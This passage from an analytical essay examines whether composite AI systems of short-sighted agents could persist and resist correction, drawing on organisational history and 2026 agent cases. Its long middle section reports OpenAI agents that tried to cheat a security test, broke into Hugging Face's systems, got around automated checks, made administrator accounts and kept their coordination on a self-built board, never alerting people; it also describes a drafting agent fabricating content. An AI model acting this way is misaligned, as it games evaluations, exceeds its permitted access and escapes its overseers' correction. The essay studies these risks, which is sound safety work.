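However, the record doesn't show that the demand lead was trying to avoid the work. In one of the eight-week situations, the company paused all 15 sold-out products in one run and none in the other, which looks more like unreliability than consistent refusal. The request also came from a colleague with no authority over the demand lead, so the episode is weak evidence of how the agents would treat an order from the people running the simulation.

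### Checks that one agent could not provide

Dividing work carefully can also make a system more honest than its components. In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) argues that human institutions don't rely on every member being trustworthy, because they separate duties and have people check one another. He applied this idea to a system for writing documents. One agent drafts the text, a second checks its claims against the sources, and a third judges the argument without seeing the sources. The software blocks the third agent's access to the sources, whereas a human reviewer could break a similar rule.

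Waites observed the system over 474 small tasks. The checking agent flagged 52% of the documents it reviewed as containing fabrication, although the drafting agent ran on a model trained to be honest. Successful projects took an average of 4.3 rounds, and their quality scores rose by 79% between the first draft and the accepted one.

In one task, the system had to review a body of research using only raw search transcripts, which did not contain enough material. Despite its training, the drafting agent invented content in the first draft. Five rounds of criticism eventually stopped the invention and moved the system towards refusing the task and proposing alternatives, although nobody had instructed it to refuse.

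Waites presents these as observations of a working system, not a controlled experiment. All the agents came from one family of models, and the system drafted the paper about itself under his direction. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the agents and how much from revising the text several times. Anthropic's experience offers some independent support for separating them. The engineer behind the later post found that agents tended to praise their own work and that a separate agent was much easier to make critical. But his first testing agents also found real faults and then talked themselves into approving the work, so separation was not enough until a person had adjusted the agents over several rounds.

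### Job titles without shared knowledge

Wang and colleagues think it is a mistake to copy human job roles onto agents without memory. They call the result a "phantom bureaucracy". In their example, a user makes a vague request to AI agents acting as product manager, developer and tester. The product manager invents a complicated feature to fill the gap. A human developer might remember that the company had rejected something similar and object, but the AI developer has no such memory and builds the feature perfectly. The tester then confirms that it matches the invented specification, so the user gets a product that nobody wanted even though each agent did its job.

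The four-problem case in MiniCorp partly supports this objection, because colleagues passed on a wrong priority instead of correcting it. But the objection applies mainly to systems in which each agent sees little more than the previous agent's message. Waites's checking agent could compare a draft with the original sources, and Anthropic's builders and testers regularly receive the original plan. In both designs, stored records provide some of what an experienced colleague in an office would remember, but they can't provide knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as why the company rejected an idea three years ago.

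Wang and colleagues also argue from imagined cases. They accept that job roles help people understand a system and hold somebody accountable for it. They propose keeping the system's memory in the shared code, where every agent can find it. This is close to Anthropic's approach, in which sessions already depend on files in the project folder.

### How the systems do on the three tests

| System | Persistence | Directedness | Resistance |
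|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's coding sessions | Yes | Yes, towards a fixed list | Not measured |
| MiniCorp | Not tested | Some, with guidance | Not measured |
| Artificial Organisations | Not tested | Within a single task | Not measured |

Anthropic's design persists by the report's definition, since the project continues as one session replaces another. MiniCorp's agents kept their roles throughout, so its researchers did not find out whether the company could survive staff turnover. Waites's system worked on separate small tasks. One of them was impossible, and the system was right to give up its assigned outcome there.

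The coding sessions are goal-directed in a limited way. Hundreds of them work through the same list of features, and a feature that fails its test stays on the list for another attempt. But the design gives them no reason to look for another way to continue the project if the user withdraws it.

None of this work measured resistance to correction or shutdown. The feature list and the plugin that sends a model back to work both keep the model from stopping too early on its own, but they don't prevent a person from stopping it. Some of the designs make outside control easier. For example, Anthropic keeps passwords and access tokens out of the environment where the model's code runs, partly because an attacker who obtained them could start new, unrestricted sessions.

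A direct test would be fairly simple. Halfway through a project, an operator could remove a feature from the list and leave the old progress notes in place. If later sessions rebuilt the feature because the notes still described it as the next job, the correction would have failed even though no session had tried to defeat it. Researchers could then repeat the test with corrected notes and see whether the feature still came back.

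## The OpenAI agents' message board of July 2026

Anthropic's engineers decided which files their coding agents would pass from one session to the next. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI set up a shared record themselves, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and along the way they broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Within a few days they had formed an organization with projects, coordinators and rules that nobody had designed for them.

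From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, ExploitGym. Each agent had its own task and ran until it used up a limited budget. Some runs ended quickly, while others lasted for days. The agents discovered one another through a shared storage service and began leaving messages there.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They found that between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and about 700 of those agents joined the break-in.

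Most of the board's members were agents that could not solve their tasks. OpenAI says in its technical report that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that could solve their tasks had little reason to look for help there.

### A founder and its successor

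The founder of the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had concluded that the task was impossible, and it used its first message to ask for ideas. About ten hours after the board began, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, and asked for the founder's full notes. The founder reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. According to the investigators' paraphrase of its reasoning, the newcomer called the founder "my predecessor" and noted a piece of work it would not have to repeat.

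The successor soon decided to delegate and sent hundreds of assignments. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the successor. By their rough estimate, it sent 20% of all assignments on the board on 9 July but only 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active.

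The founder was still running later on 9 July, so it overlapped with its successor. The successor could ask the founder questions, as a new forest ranger could ask the district clerk, whereas Anthropic's coding sessions have only the files to consult.

The notes also passed on a mistake. The founder told its successor that the test included a strict check on how agents had reached their answers. Agents had inferred this from a published paper about the test, but as far as the investigators know, OpenAI did not use such a check. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to get past it. They could not easily discover the mistake, because each agent was scored only after it had finished. New agents were unlikely to correct the error, unlike the newcomers in March's simulation, because most were copies of one model and could all read the same paper.

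### Owners, holds and vetoes

The agents had to share files and equipment, so they developed rules for managing them. A file or project could have an owner. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, or VETO to block a proposal. Wijk and colleagues counted 3,810 coordinating messages of this general kind posted by the end of 13 July.

In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was supposed to write to that location. The teammate found a precedent in which another agent had waited for a set time and then made an emergency replacement. It announced a countdown in the same way and restored the file after nobody vetoed the plan. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate and put a hold on further changes.

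The rules sometimes failed. One agent gave the others about forty seconds to veto a risky proposal, then took their silence as consent. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a hold. But at least one veto on ethical grounds worked. An agent asked permission to email a researcher outside OpenAI, a second agent objected that this would be improper, and the first dropped the idea. Wijk and colleagues describe complaints about broken holds but no penalties, so members seem to have followed the rules mostly voluntarily.

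Personal mailboxes became a convention through both separate invention and copying. An agent created the first clear example on the evening of 9 July, but nobody ever posted in it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first, had the same idea and told others how to use it. A third mailbox appeared eight hours after that, and within minutes another agent had inspected it and decided to copy what it called a new convention. That agent's own mailbox eventually held 124 entries. The two separate inventions suggest that the agents shared a tendency, or at least a problem, since the main list of messages had become very long.

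On 13 July an agent admitted it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted action. Agents then began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys so readers could check who sent them. According to the investigators' records, 19 agents posted keys in less than two and a half hours, and they signed 429 messages that day. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

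### Helping a group they would soon leave

Some coordinators asked members with little budget left to run experiments that might ruin their own chance of passing the test. The results would sometimes reach the board only after the volunteer's run had ended. According to the investigators' paraphrase, one volunteer noted that it would not see the outcome and described the work as altruistic.

In Cremer's model, members who are about to leave do no work, but on the board, agents near the end of their runs were the preferred volunteers because they had the least to lose. Wijk and colleagues found only a few cases in which agents explicitly traded favours, so the hope of repayment does not explain much of the volunteering.

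Many volunteers believed that something earlier in their run had already disqualified them. One still had a very large budget and did not want to finish early, but eventually concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay for two hours, until another urged it to keep its word. It appears to have agreed, but the investigators are not certain it went through with the experiment. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments cancelled its own attempt minutes before finishing, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

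These sacrifices count against the idea that the agents were myopic, but how strongly depends on what each volunteer had left to lose. A myopic agent that is certain to fail has no reason to accept or refuse a request for help. If it has a 2% chance of passing and the experiment would destroy that chance, it should refuse. But suppose the results would raise the chances of 300 later finishers by one percentage point each, or three extra passes on average. An agent that gives another agent's pass just 1% of the weight it gives its own would gain 0.03 and lose 0.02, so even this slight concern for later agents would be enough to make it volunteer.

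A trained habit could have the same effect. OpenAI trains its leading models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it had trained the main model in this incident for persistence and collaboration. An agent trained this way might agree to a colleague's request without weighing the future. Nobody has shown that these agents were myopic, and they may well not have been, so their behaviour is weak evidence about what strictly myopic components would do.

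But much of the cooperation required no sacrifice. The investigators used an AI classifier to sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined the break-in during the busiest hour for joining. It found that 97 were interested in how the test was scored, a reason connected with their own task, and 21 wanted to help peers or the group. A large joint project can attract members who care only about their own results, if each expects to benefit before its run ends.

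### What kept the board going

The group lost its messages once and many of its members once, and later agents found what remained. These events help to separate the effects of the files, the coordinators and the agents' shared tendencies, although nobody planned them as experiments.

OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for one another since May, when some did so during training. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a board that agents were using in an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents took down the storage service. OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy on 6 July, which erased every message. The first agents in the investigators' records started on the evening of 7 July, and by the next afternoon some of them had a new board. About five hours later, an agent that did not know about this board started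 the main one.

The old files were gone, so they cannot explain this. Weber's officials could manage without their files because they already knew the rules, but these agents were probably new too. Only the model and the situation, with its unsolvable tasks and shared storage, remained.

The model may have learned the practice from the earlier boards. OpenAI says it trained the main model while agents had an unintended message board. In rare cases during training, agents learned to use improvised channels, and the training then reinforced the habit. The wipe removed the messages but not anything the model had learned from such episodes. However, Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised boards among other companies' agents, so OpenAI's training is unlikely to be the only cause.

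The number of agents also matters. If only one agent in 10,000 would think of starting a board, and 30,000 agents run independently, the chance that at least one thinks of it is about 95%. The others only have to find the messages and reply. A tendency too rare to notice when testing a few agents could therefore produce a board almost every time in a run of this size.

The boards of 8 July were arguably new organizations, because they had no messages and no known members from the old one. The case is more like a town whose residents keep founding chess clubs than a single club that outlives its founders.

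The second event tested the role of coordinators. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the members stopped at once. The eleven agents that an AI analysis ranked as the most important coordinators of the break-in were all gone by early that day. The investigators do not know why the agents stopped, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs, because the agents had not been discussing a common deadline.

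Activity fell sharply, but it's hard to say how much of this was due to losing the coordinators. The board had also lost many ordinary members, and the break-in had produced little that helped with the test. The remaining agents kept working together. On 13 July they returned to an earlier project, and the agent that posted the first signed message became an important coordinator. The signing rule appeared more than a day after the old coordinators had stopped. It seems that agents could replace a coordinator fairly easily as long as the messages and enough members remained.

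The stored messages also helped agents that had not been replaced. An agent could lose its recent memory when its machine restarted, but its messages stayed on the board. Some agents therefore saved copies of their notes there, and one later found messages it did not remember sending.

In the third event, a later set of agents found the board and adopted the earlier agents' practice of signing. Wijk and colleagues noticed this but did not investigate, because it happened after the period they had agreed to study. The event suggests that newcomers can learn a convention from files, although some of the earlier agents may still have been there to teach it. The later group may have been fairly small. The investigators could sort about 70,700 messages by type, excluding files, and fewer than 400 of these came after 13 July, but they left thousands of other entries unsorted.

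OpenAI reports a clearer case of one model using files left by another. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model, with different later-stage training, found and reused material that earlier agents had left in the shared storage. These agents did not need to have learned anything from the earlier boards in training, because they could find the material in the storage.

| Event | Earlier files | Earlier coordinators | Model | What followed |
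|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe of 6 July | Erased | Probably gone | Same main model | New boards within three days |
| Exits of 12 July | Kept | Main ones gone | Same main model | Less activity, but new rules and a new coordinator |
| Later arrivals | Kept | Unknown | Unknown | Newcomers took up signing |
| Reuse on 19 July | Kept | Unknown | Different | Agents reused old material |

None of these events shows what would happen if the files were gone and the agents had different tendencies. The nearest evidence is a preliminary experiment in which OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses for its public coding product. The tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. The experiment did not measure whether agents would start a message board, but it suggests that a seemingly fixed tendency of a model can depend heavily on its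 instructions.

### How much the investigators could see

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning. They estimate that the records cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. To check, they picked 100 messages at random and identified the likely sender of 99.

The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, far too little time to read all the records, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice, and they often accepted the point of view of the agents they were studying. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, running about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they are not confident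 that they would have noticed if it had.

This matters most for the stories about cooperation. Wijk and colleagues warn that the AI analysis may have made the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were. Message counts are less prone to this problem than explanations of why an agent volunteered. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report, and it limited how many passages of the agents' reasoning the investigators could quote word for word.

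About 95% of the agents ran on the main research model, so the board is close to a single case, involving one model in one test. The investigators could not question that model and did not study how its behaviour arose in training, so the account of its training comes from OpenAI alone.

### Whether anyone defended the board

The agents' project was directed, in that they pursued a shared aim for several days and tried another approach when one failed. But the investigators reported nothing that amounted to defending the board against closure, and nobody tried to close it while they were watching. The wipe of 6 July was part of a repair, and according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the messages' significance.

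When Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, some noticed that things had stopped working. One thought a service might be overloaded or under maintenance and decided to wait. Another told the board that its access no longer worked. Agents often tried to get around automated security checks, but Wijk and colleagues describe these efforts as fairly myopic, meaning that the agents dealt with whatever blocked their next step. They found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to avoid detection by people. One agent considered keeping a discovery off the board, in case heavy use led somebody to fix the weakness.

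The agents also did nothing to invite correction. Between three and six of them considered alerting a person, but none did. Some took their concerns to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority. This falls short of the standard for a corrigible system, even though nobody had ordered the agents to resist correction.

OpenAI shut the board down on 20 July, a day after a new alert. Responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI later removed the whole storage service from the agents' environment and shut down the main model. In its account of the response, OpenAI mentions no attempt by agents to keep the board open. The administrator accounts could have made the closure harder, even if the agents created them for another purpose. But the board lasted twelve days mainly because the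 people who could have closed it did not recognize what it was.

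## How much carries over to composite AI

The table compares OpenAI's message board with the other main cases and gives the mechanism that probably did most of the work in each.

| Case | Service term | Horizon | Main mechanism | Persistence | Directedness | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March of Dimes | Brief duties for volunteers, decades for the president | Long at the top | Leaders' planning, ties among volunteers | Yes | Yes, but the aim changed | Hardly tested |
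| US Forest Service | Two or three years per post | Long careers | Member selection, written procedure, role incentives | Yes | Yes, on fire | Some, until Congress and the courts intervened |
| Cigarette companies | About six years for most Philip Morris chiefs, 21 for one | Mixed | Role incentives, lawyers' planning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US forces in Vietnam | Six to twelve months | Long careers | Role incentives, transmission of doctrine | Yes | Weak, since failing methods continued | Some |
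| Afghanistan reconstruction | A year or less | Unclear | None strong enough | Yes, for two decades | No | Not tested |
| Term-limited legislatures | Six to twelve years | Long political careers | Knowledge held by permanent officials | Yes | No single aim | Not measured |
| US federal agencies | Varies | Varies | Population selection, legal protection | Often not | Not measured | Depends on law and allies |
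| Laboratory groups | A few rounds | Mostly one session | Transmission | Odd practices faded, easy ones lasted | No | Slight |
| Language-model conventions | No replacement | Unknown | Role incentives | Convention lasted | No | Varied with the model |
| Anthropic's coding sessions | One session | Unknown | Written procedure | Yes | Yes, towards a fixed list | Not measured |
| OpenAI agents' board | Hours to days | Unknown | Shared tendencies, stored messages | Yes, for days | Yes, for days | None seen |

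Wherever a direction lasted, something pushed newcomers towards it, such as a manual, a promotion system, a growing legal bill or a list of unfinished features. In Afghanistan, nothing pushed newcomers strongly enough to make a direction last.

The cases differ most in who was looking ahead. The cigarette companies resisted most clearly, and they had lawyers planning their defence for decades. In none of the cases did an organization whose members were known to be short-sighted resist being changed or closed, which is the combination that matters most for a composite AI.

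### The argument by analogy

The argument from these organizations to AI systems has five steps:

1. Some organizations whose members serve briefly persist, keep steering towards an outcome and resist attempts to change them.
2. Identifiable mechanisms, such as manuals and role incentives, produce this.
3. Those mechanisms do not need members who hold the long-run goal.
4. A composite AI can contain the same mechanisms.
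5. So a composite AI could resist correction even if none of its components would choose to.

The conclusion claims only a possibility. That makes it fairly easy to accept, but it doesn't help much in deciding how worried to be.

Some organizations with short-serving members pass all three tests. The cigarette companies are the best example, though some of their executives stayed for a long time. The Forest Service comes close, but its rangers had short postings within long careers. An argument that goes from short-serving people to short-sighted components switches from how long members serve to how far ahead components look.

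The evidence about mechanisms is better for persistence and directedness than for resistance. Real organizations used several mechanisms at once, so it's hard to know which were indispensable. The laboratory experiments separate the mechanisms more cleanly, but the practices that survived in them were ways of choosing letters or numbers, and nobody with authority over the group was trying to abolish those practices.

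The claim that members need not hold the long-run goal is the weakest part of the argument, because an organization where few members hold that goal is very different from one where none do. The March of Dimes volunteers could ignore the distant future because O'Connor didn't, and temporary firefighters followed a rule that career officers had written and enforced.

A composite AI also needs something to keep its goal fixed. If a person does this, the long-run goal is hers, and she can usually change it. If a planning run wrote the goal into a file and then ended, the file can guide hundreds of later runs without anyone thinking about the goal again. But a file does not update itself when circumstances change or generate new ways to defend the goal, so a system of myopic components that follows one is more likely to pursue the goal rigidly than to protect it cunningly.

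### What still works on a myopic component

Arrangements in which a successor repays today's effort, such as Cremer's seniority scheme, fail on strictly myopic components.

Developers could restore the arrangement without noticing. Suppose they score each run that writes a handover note by whether the next run succeeds, and train the model on those scores. Training will favour notes that help the next run, so the model will write them as if it cared about what happens after its own session. If developers score every run by how the whole project turns out, the model's effective horizon may grow to cover the project. Anyone selling a system for long projects has a commercial reason to train it this way.

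Continuing with a bad plan can also be the best choice within a single session, as silence was for each cigarette executive in the growing-bill model. When the hospital moves its appointment records to a new database, each run has 60 minutes and aims only to finish its own step, which takes 50. An early run discovers that the plan stores dates in the wrong format. The run doesn't have the 30 minutes needed to correct this, but it can work around the error in 5. Each workaround adds 10 minutes to the time the correction will take. After twenty workarounds, the correction will take 230 minutes, nearly four sessions, and no run has had a reason to begin it.

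If an engineer tells the next run to fix the format but leaves its task unchanged, the run may write another workaround and report success. A run has every reason to fix the format if she makes that a separate task and allows enough time for it. The people in charge of a composite AI usually set its components' tasks, whereas a regulator has much less control over what a chief executive gains or loses. This mechanism should therefore be easier to break in a composite AI, provided somebody knows about the problem.

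Written procedure is more worrying because it requires only that components follow stored text. Suppose the engineer cancels a step in the hospital's plan. The step also appears in ten other notes, test scripts and summaries, and she has an independent 90% chance of finding and correcting each one. The chance that she corrects all ten is about 35%. One missed copy could lead a later run to put the step back, which would count as resistance even though no component was trying to oppose her.

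The same obedience can help the engineer. If every run gives her current instructions priority over old notes and reports any conflict between them, one leftover copy of an old note does little damage. So a composite AI's written procedure can help or hinder correction, depending on which text takes priority.

Population selection requires something that keeps some prompts, files or models and drops others. Developers do this when they compare test results to decide which model to release. Engineers keep prompts that raise scores, and customers keep paying for products that finish the job. Inside the system, a search tool may retrieve some old notes for a new run and not others.

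This can favour persistence without anyone intending it. Suppose one version of an agent stops to ask whenever it receives an unclear request to halt, and completes 90% of its tasks, while another carries on and completes 94%. A team that looks only at completion rates will keep the second.

Messages can also spread because components tend to pass them on, whether or not they are true. For example, messages might have to pass through eight levels of components to reach the person in charge, with components at each level forwarding 60% of ordinary messages and 90% of those marked urgent. If 5% of the original messages are marked urgent, about 57% of those that reach the top will be. The person in charge will then get a distorted picture of what needs correcting, even if every component is trying to help.

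But selection favours resistance only if the people or programs doing the selecting reward it or fail to notice it. A developer who discards every version that ignores a stop request will select for compliance, at least in situations that resemble the tests. Congress may have selected for compliance among federal agencies in a similar way.

In a composite AI, choosing the model takes the place of selecting members. Files can also pass on practices far more accurately than people can, because an exact copy loses nothing. The planted exaggerations in the light experiments faded, but an odd practice could last much longer in a composite AI, unless each run rewords the file.

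### Employees and components

Components have no pension to protect, as a ranger does, so they lack one of the most common human motives for defending an organization. But employees' outside lives and loyalties can also lead them to leave, complain to a newspaper or sue their employer, as Gene Bernardi did at the Forest Service. Components have no outside lives, so the people in charge may get fewer warnings, and no agent on OpenAI's board warned them.

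*Why Large Bureaucratic Organizations?* tentatively proposes that a desire for dominance explains much of what looks like inefficiency in large organizations. Companies and agencies grow as displays of dominance and submission, limited mainly by their budgets. If this is right, the components of a composite AI may lack a powerful motive for building and protecting a hierarchy. They could still imitate the habit, since language models learn from what people write.

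Components need computing power rather than pay. When Congress denied the Bureau of Mines its funding, the bureau took up to three months to close. An operator can cut off a component in seconds, which gives people much more control over components than over a human organization. But unlike unpaid employees, who eventually go home, forgotten components can keep working as long as their account has credit.

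It matters whether the operator cuts off the computing power or asks the components to stop. Suppose 100 components are running and each has an independent 1% chance of ignoring a stop request. The chance that all of them stop is about 37%. If they are copies of one model, their failures may not be independent, so one request might stop all of them while a differently worded one fails on many. Cutting off their computing power stops them whether or not they would obey a request, provided they have no other supply.

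Copying also protects a system against losing important members. A developer can start a replacement for a lost coordinator almost at once, and on OpenAI's board another agent took up the coordinator's work without anyone arranging it. Removing a few key components may therefore achieve less than replacing the head of an agency.

Sharing one set of weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how a model responds) may make a composite AI's direction harder to change from within. *Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations* (2019) argues that organizations can change their goals quickly because their conduct results from people and units with conflicting aims. Pressure from outsiders makes their goals even less stable. Reformers often find an ally inside, as environmental groups eventually did among the Forest Service's biologists. Copies of a single model may contain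 no such dissenting group, but an operator can still change their direction from outside by replacing the model.

Operators can also reset a component to an earlier state and test it repeatedly in the same situation. If it ignores a stop request once in every 1,000 trials on average, 3,000 independent trials have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. An inspector could never test a ranger so thoroughly. But a test will miss a failure that depends on old notes or other components unless the testers include them. Records of a component's reasoning are useful only if somebody has time to read them, as METR and Redwood's investigators discovered.

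A composite AI's most obvious advantage over people who want to correct it is speed. A large company can do far more work in a year than one person can, but it cannot react to a surprise faster than the employees who decide what to do. Governments are slow too, but they can often catch up with a company. A composite AI could revise its plan and start a hundred new runs before its supervisor finished reading the first alert.

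### Processes that can change hands

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) generalizes the idea of an organization that outlasts its members to a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to continue regardless of which agents carry out which steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. People take turns at the front, and someone who stops to look in a shop window catches up. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else may be easier than persuading one person to leave the group.

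Critch thinks such a process usually depends on a control loop, which is feedback that brings it back on course. In his main story, companies automate their management because firms that don't are falling behind. Their AI systems trade with one another faster and faster, until people can no longer follow what the companies are doing. The companies eventually use up resources that people need to survive. In other versions, engineering jobs disappear before management jobs, or banks automate themselves to keep up. The order matters little because competition pushes every version in the same direction.

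In one version, people ask their governments to shut the system down, but this would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Weber described a similar dependence on bureaucracy. Such dependence is a powerful source of resistance to shutdown even if no component values the system's survival, because people defend the system.

Critch's process is a whole economy of competing firms, much larger than the composite AI considered here. Its control loop is mainly population selection. He avoids calling the process an agent and accepts that some such processes are good. He recommends giving AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside and reducing the competitive pressure on them.

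One objection is that an AI system that really served its company's shareholders would not let them starve. It could compete just as hard, explain the danger to the board and use the profits as the shareholders wished. A system that kept the board content from day to day while drifting from what the board wanted would be an ordinary failure to align a single system with its users. On this view, the structure of the economy adds little to the problem.

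The cost of serving people might also be too small for competition to eliminate quickly. Suppose wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income that its owner reinvests. One company spends 5% of its income on people and reinvests 95%, while its rivals reinvest 99%. When the rivals have grown 10,000-fold, the first company will have grown about 6,900-fold, so it will have lost less than a third of its size relative to them.

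A defender of Critch's view can reply that alignment is a matter of degree. Under competitive pressure, a board may let its AI manager act faster than anyone can check. If each decision has a 0.01% chance of being one the board would not have wanted, there is a 63% chance of at least one such decision in 10,000. A single unwanted decision needn't be a disaster, but people may not notice if the errors start to accumulate in one direction.

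Another objection, from a reader's comment on Critch's post, is that the stories assume a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Real companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers can object to changes. Selection in a real economy may be slower and less consistent than the stories require.

For composite AI, much of this dispute depends on whether the components aim to help correction succeed. A myopic component is indifferent to what happens after its episode. That indifference removes one reason to obstruct the engineer, but gives the component no reason to search for the old instruction that she missed. A component that aimed to help her correction succeed would search for it. The objection to Critch is therefore persuasive for components that actively support correction, and much less so for components that are only short-sighted.

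### Supervising components like junior officials

Danzig (2022), in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, treats all three as inventions for processing more information than one human mind can handle. They do this by reducing the world to narrow inputs. A bureaucracy uses entries on forms, a market uses prices, and a computer uses bits. Each then searches them for patterns without understanding everything that shaped them. This is why a benefits office can reject an eligible person whose circumstances don't fit any box on the form.

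Danzig thinks an evolving AI system should be controlled more like a junior official than like a machine, which engineers usually test carefully and then approve. After training and certification, officials still face probation, supervision, audits, and promotion or removal. A company could similarly let a component edit test files for a month before allowing it to edit patients' records, and withdraw that permission if an audit found a problem.

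Probation works differently for myopic components. An official on probation behaves well partly because he wants to keep his job, but a component with no stake in later sessions has no such incentive. Its behavior on probation can still help people decide what access to give it next. Probation then works through selection rather than deterrence, so it could fail if the component behaves differently when it can tell it's being tested.

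Danzig also notes that societies developed controls for markets and bureaucracies over centuries, and warns that machine intelligence will leave less time to react. He expects the most immediate problems to come from bureaucracies and markets using machine intelligence. A composite AI will normally operate inside a company or agency with its own managers, budgets and reasons to continue. If a manager's bonus depends on the AI project, she may keep it running despite warnings from its components. An outsider would then face resistance from an ordinary human organization, even though the AI itself does not try to stay running.

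A bureaucracy may also have to pursue several competing goals rather than carry out a single one from the top. During the Depression, the US Works Progress Administration had to balance immediate help for the unemployed against stimulating the wider economy. No calculation could settle how much of one to trade for the other, so officials had to make political choices. Much of what a leader calls resistance may be subordinates trying to reconcile conflicting orders.

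Composite AI has the same problem. Suppose a hospital manager tells an AI system to cut waiting times and protect doctors from overwork. One component may add evening appointments while another keeps removing them. If she then asks for shorter waits, little may change, even though every component is trying to follow her instructions. Making the components more obedient would not solve this, because she has not decided how to trade off waiting times against doctors' workload.

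### Whether small tasks can add up to a large project

A composite AI can only resist competently if it can divide a large problem into tasks that small components can solve. Companies often find this difficult even when their staff mean well. The division has to let someone work on one part without knowing everything about the others. If the problem has few places where it can be divided this way, adding more workers won't help much, and one subproblem that nobody knows how to divide can hold up the entire project.

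Companies accomplish things that no employee could do alone, and AI components have some advantages over employees. A designer can spend a month improving a handover procedure and then give it to 10,000 copies of a component, while a company would have to train 10,000 people. Copies may also have fewer rivalries. Information may still fail to reach the right place, because even workers with identical aims can misjudge how much trouble a request will cause someone else.

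Adding workers helps less when they think alike. Suppose the quality of a worker's ideas averages 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and the group can always recognize its best idea. With 100 independent workers, the best idea will average about 150. If all the workers share three-quarters of the variance, as copies of one model might, the best idea will average about 125. The best idea may also be hard to recognize, so the real gain could be smaller.

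By 2026, Anthropic's coding sessions and OpenAI's agents could divide up a good deal of work, though MiniCorp's agents had trouble handling several urgent problems at once.

Poor coordination would make a clever, organized defence against shutdown less likely. It could also make a system harder to correct, because an instruction to change the plan might not reach the right components. A control that doesn't depend on the system's internal messages would therefore be a better way to stop the whole system.

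### Institutions designed to keep a goal

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) draws the much bolder conclusion that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make extremely stable institutions feasible. With enough investment, it argues, such an institution could pursue a chosen set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The paper takes AGI to mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a particular human.

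Digital error correction can preserve information almost perfectly, and copies kept in many places can survive a local disaster. AI systems could also preserve a way of judging new situations, which a written rule often cannot do, so an institution would no longer have to rely on each generation to understand what its founders meant.

A stored goal is not enough if the systems carrying it out change as they learn. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore suggests frequently returning a system to a well-tested state when its task needs little memory. For an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy with the original values and tell it only what it needs to know. Other systems could supervise those that need longer memories.

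Many systems with slightly different backgrounds could also vote, which would remove most random errors. If eleven systems each have an independent 10% chance of deciding wrongly, the majority will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Voting won't help if they all make the same mistake. Testing and transparency tools might reveal some shared mistakes, and a very conservative institution could avoid situations that might lead its systems to question their original values.

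These methods could work with components that serve short terms, because a reset prevents earlier experience from accumulating, and they do not require every component to look millions of years ahead. But the proposed institution is more than a collection of myopic parts. Its specialized systems would want to do whatever a more thorough decision process recommended, so the design still relies on suitable motives.

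The argument also relies on several strong assumptions. People must first learn how to align AI systems with chosen values. The longest-lasting institution would need military and economic dominance to protect itself from outsiders. *AGI and Lock-in* claims that such an institution would be technically feasible but does not predict that anyone will build one. The coding projects and OpenAI's board do not show that an organization could last on this scale.

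Stability need not prevent correction. *AGI and Lock-in* allows for an institution whose values can change only through particular people's decisions. A composite AI could likewise preserve a rule that it must stop when an authorized person asks. Resets and backups would then help keep the system correctable. The same methods would be dangerous if the stored goal left out that rule, or if the wrong person controlled who was authorized.

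Several designs from 2026 use institutional rules in this more modest way. A system could combine Waites's separate checking agents, *Relic*'s externally stored rules and Wang and colleagues' fading patches. It could then have independent checks, a clear record of who may change a rule, and an easier way to remove outdated instructions.

Agents that are copies of one another may share a blind spot, which makes their checks less independent than they appear. The people in charge would also have to exempt shutdown rules from fading and test them regularly.

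Sunset laws suggest another safeguard. An operator could set a project to end every Friday unless an engineer renewed it, and enforce the deadline with software outside the components' control, so that no component would have to agree to stop. The engineer would need time to understand what she was renewing. Even with that time, she might renew it too easily, since legislators seem to have often renewed the New Deal organizations that had closing dates.
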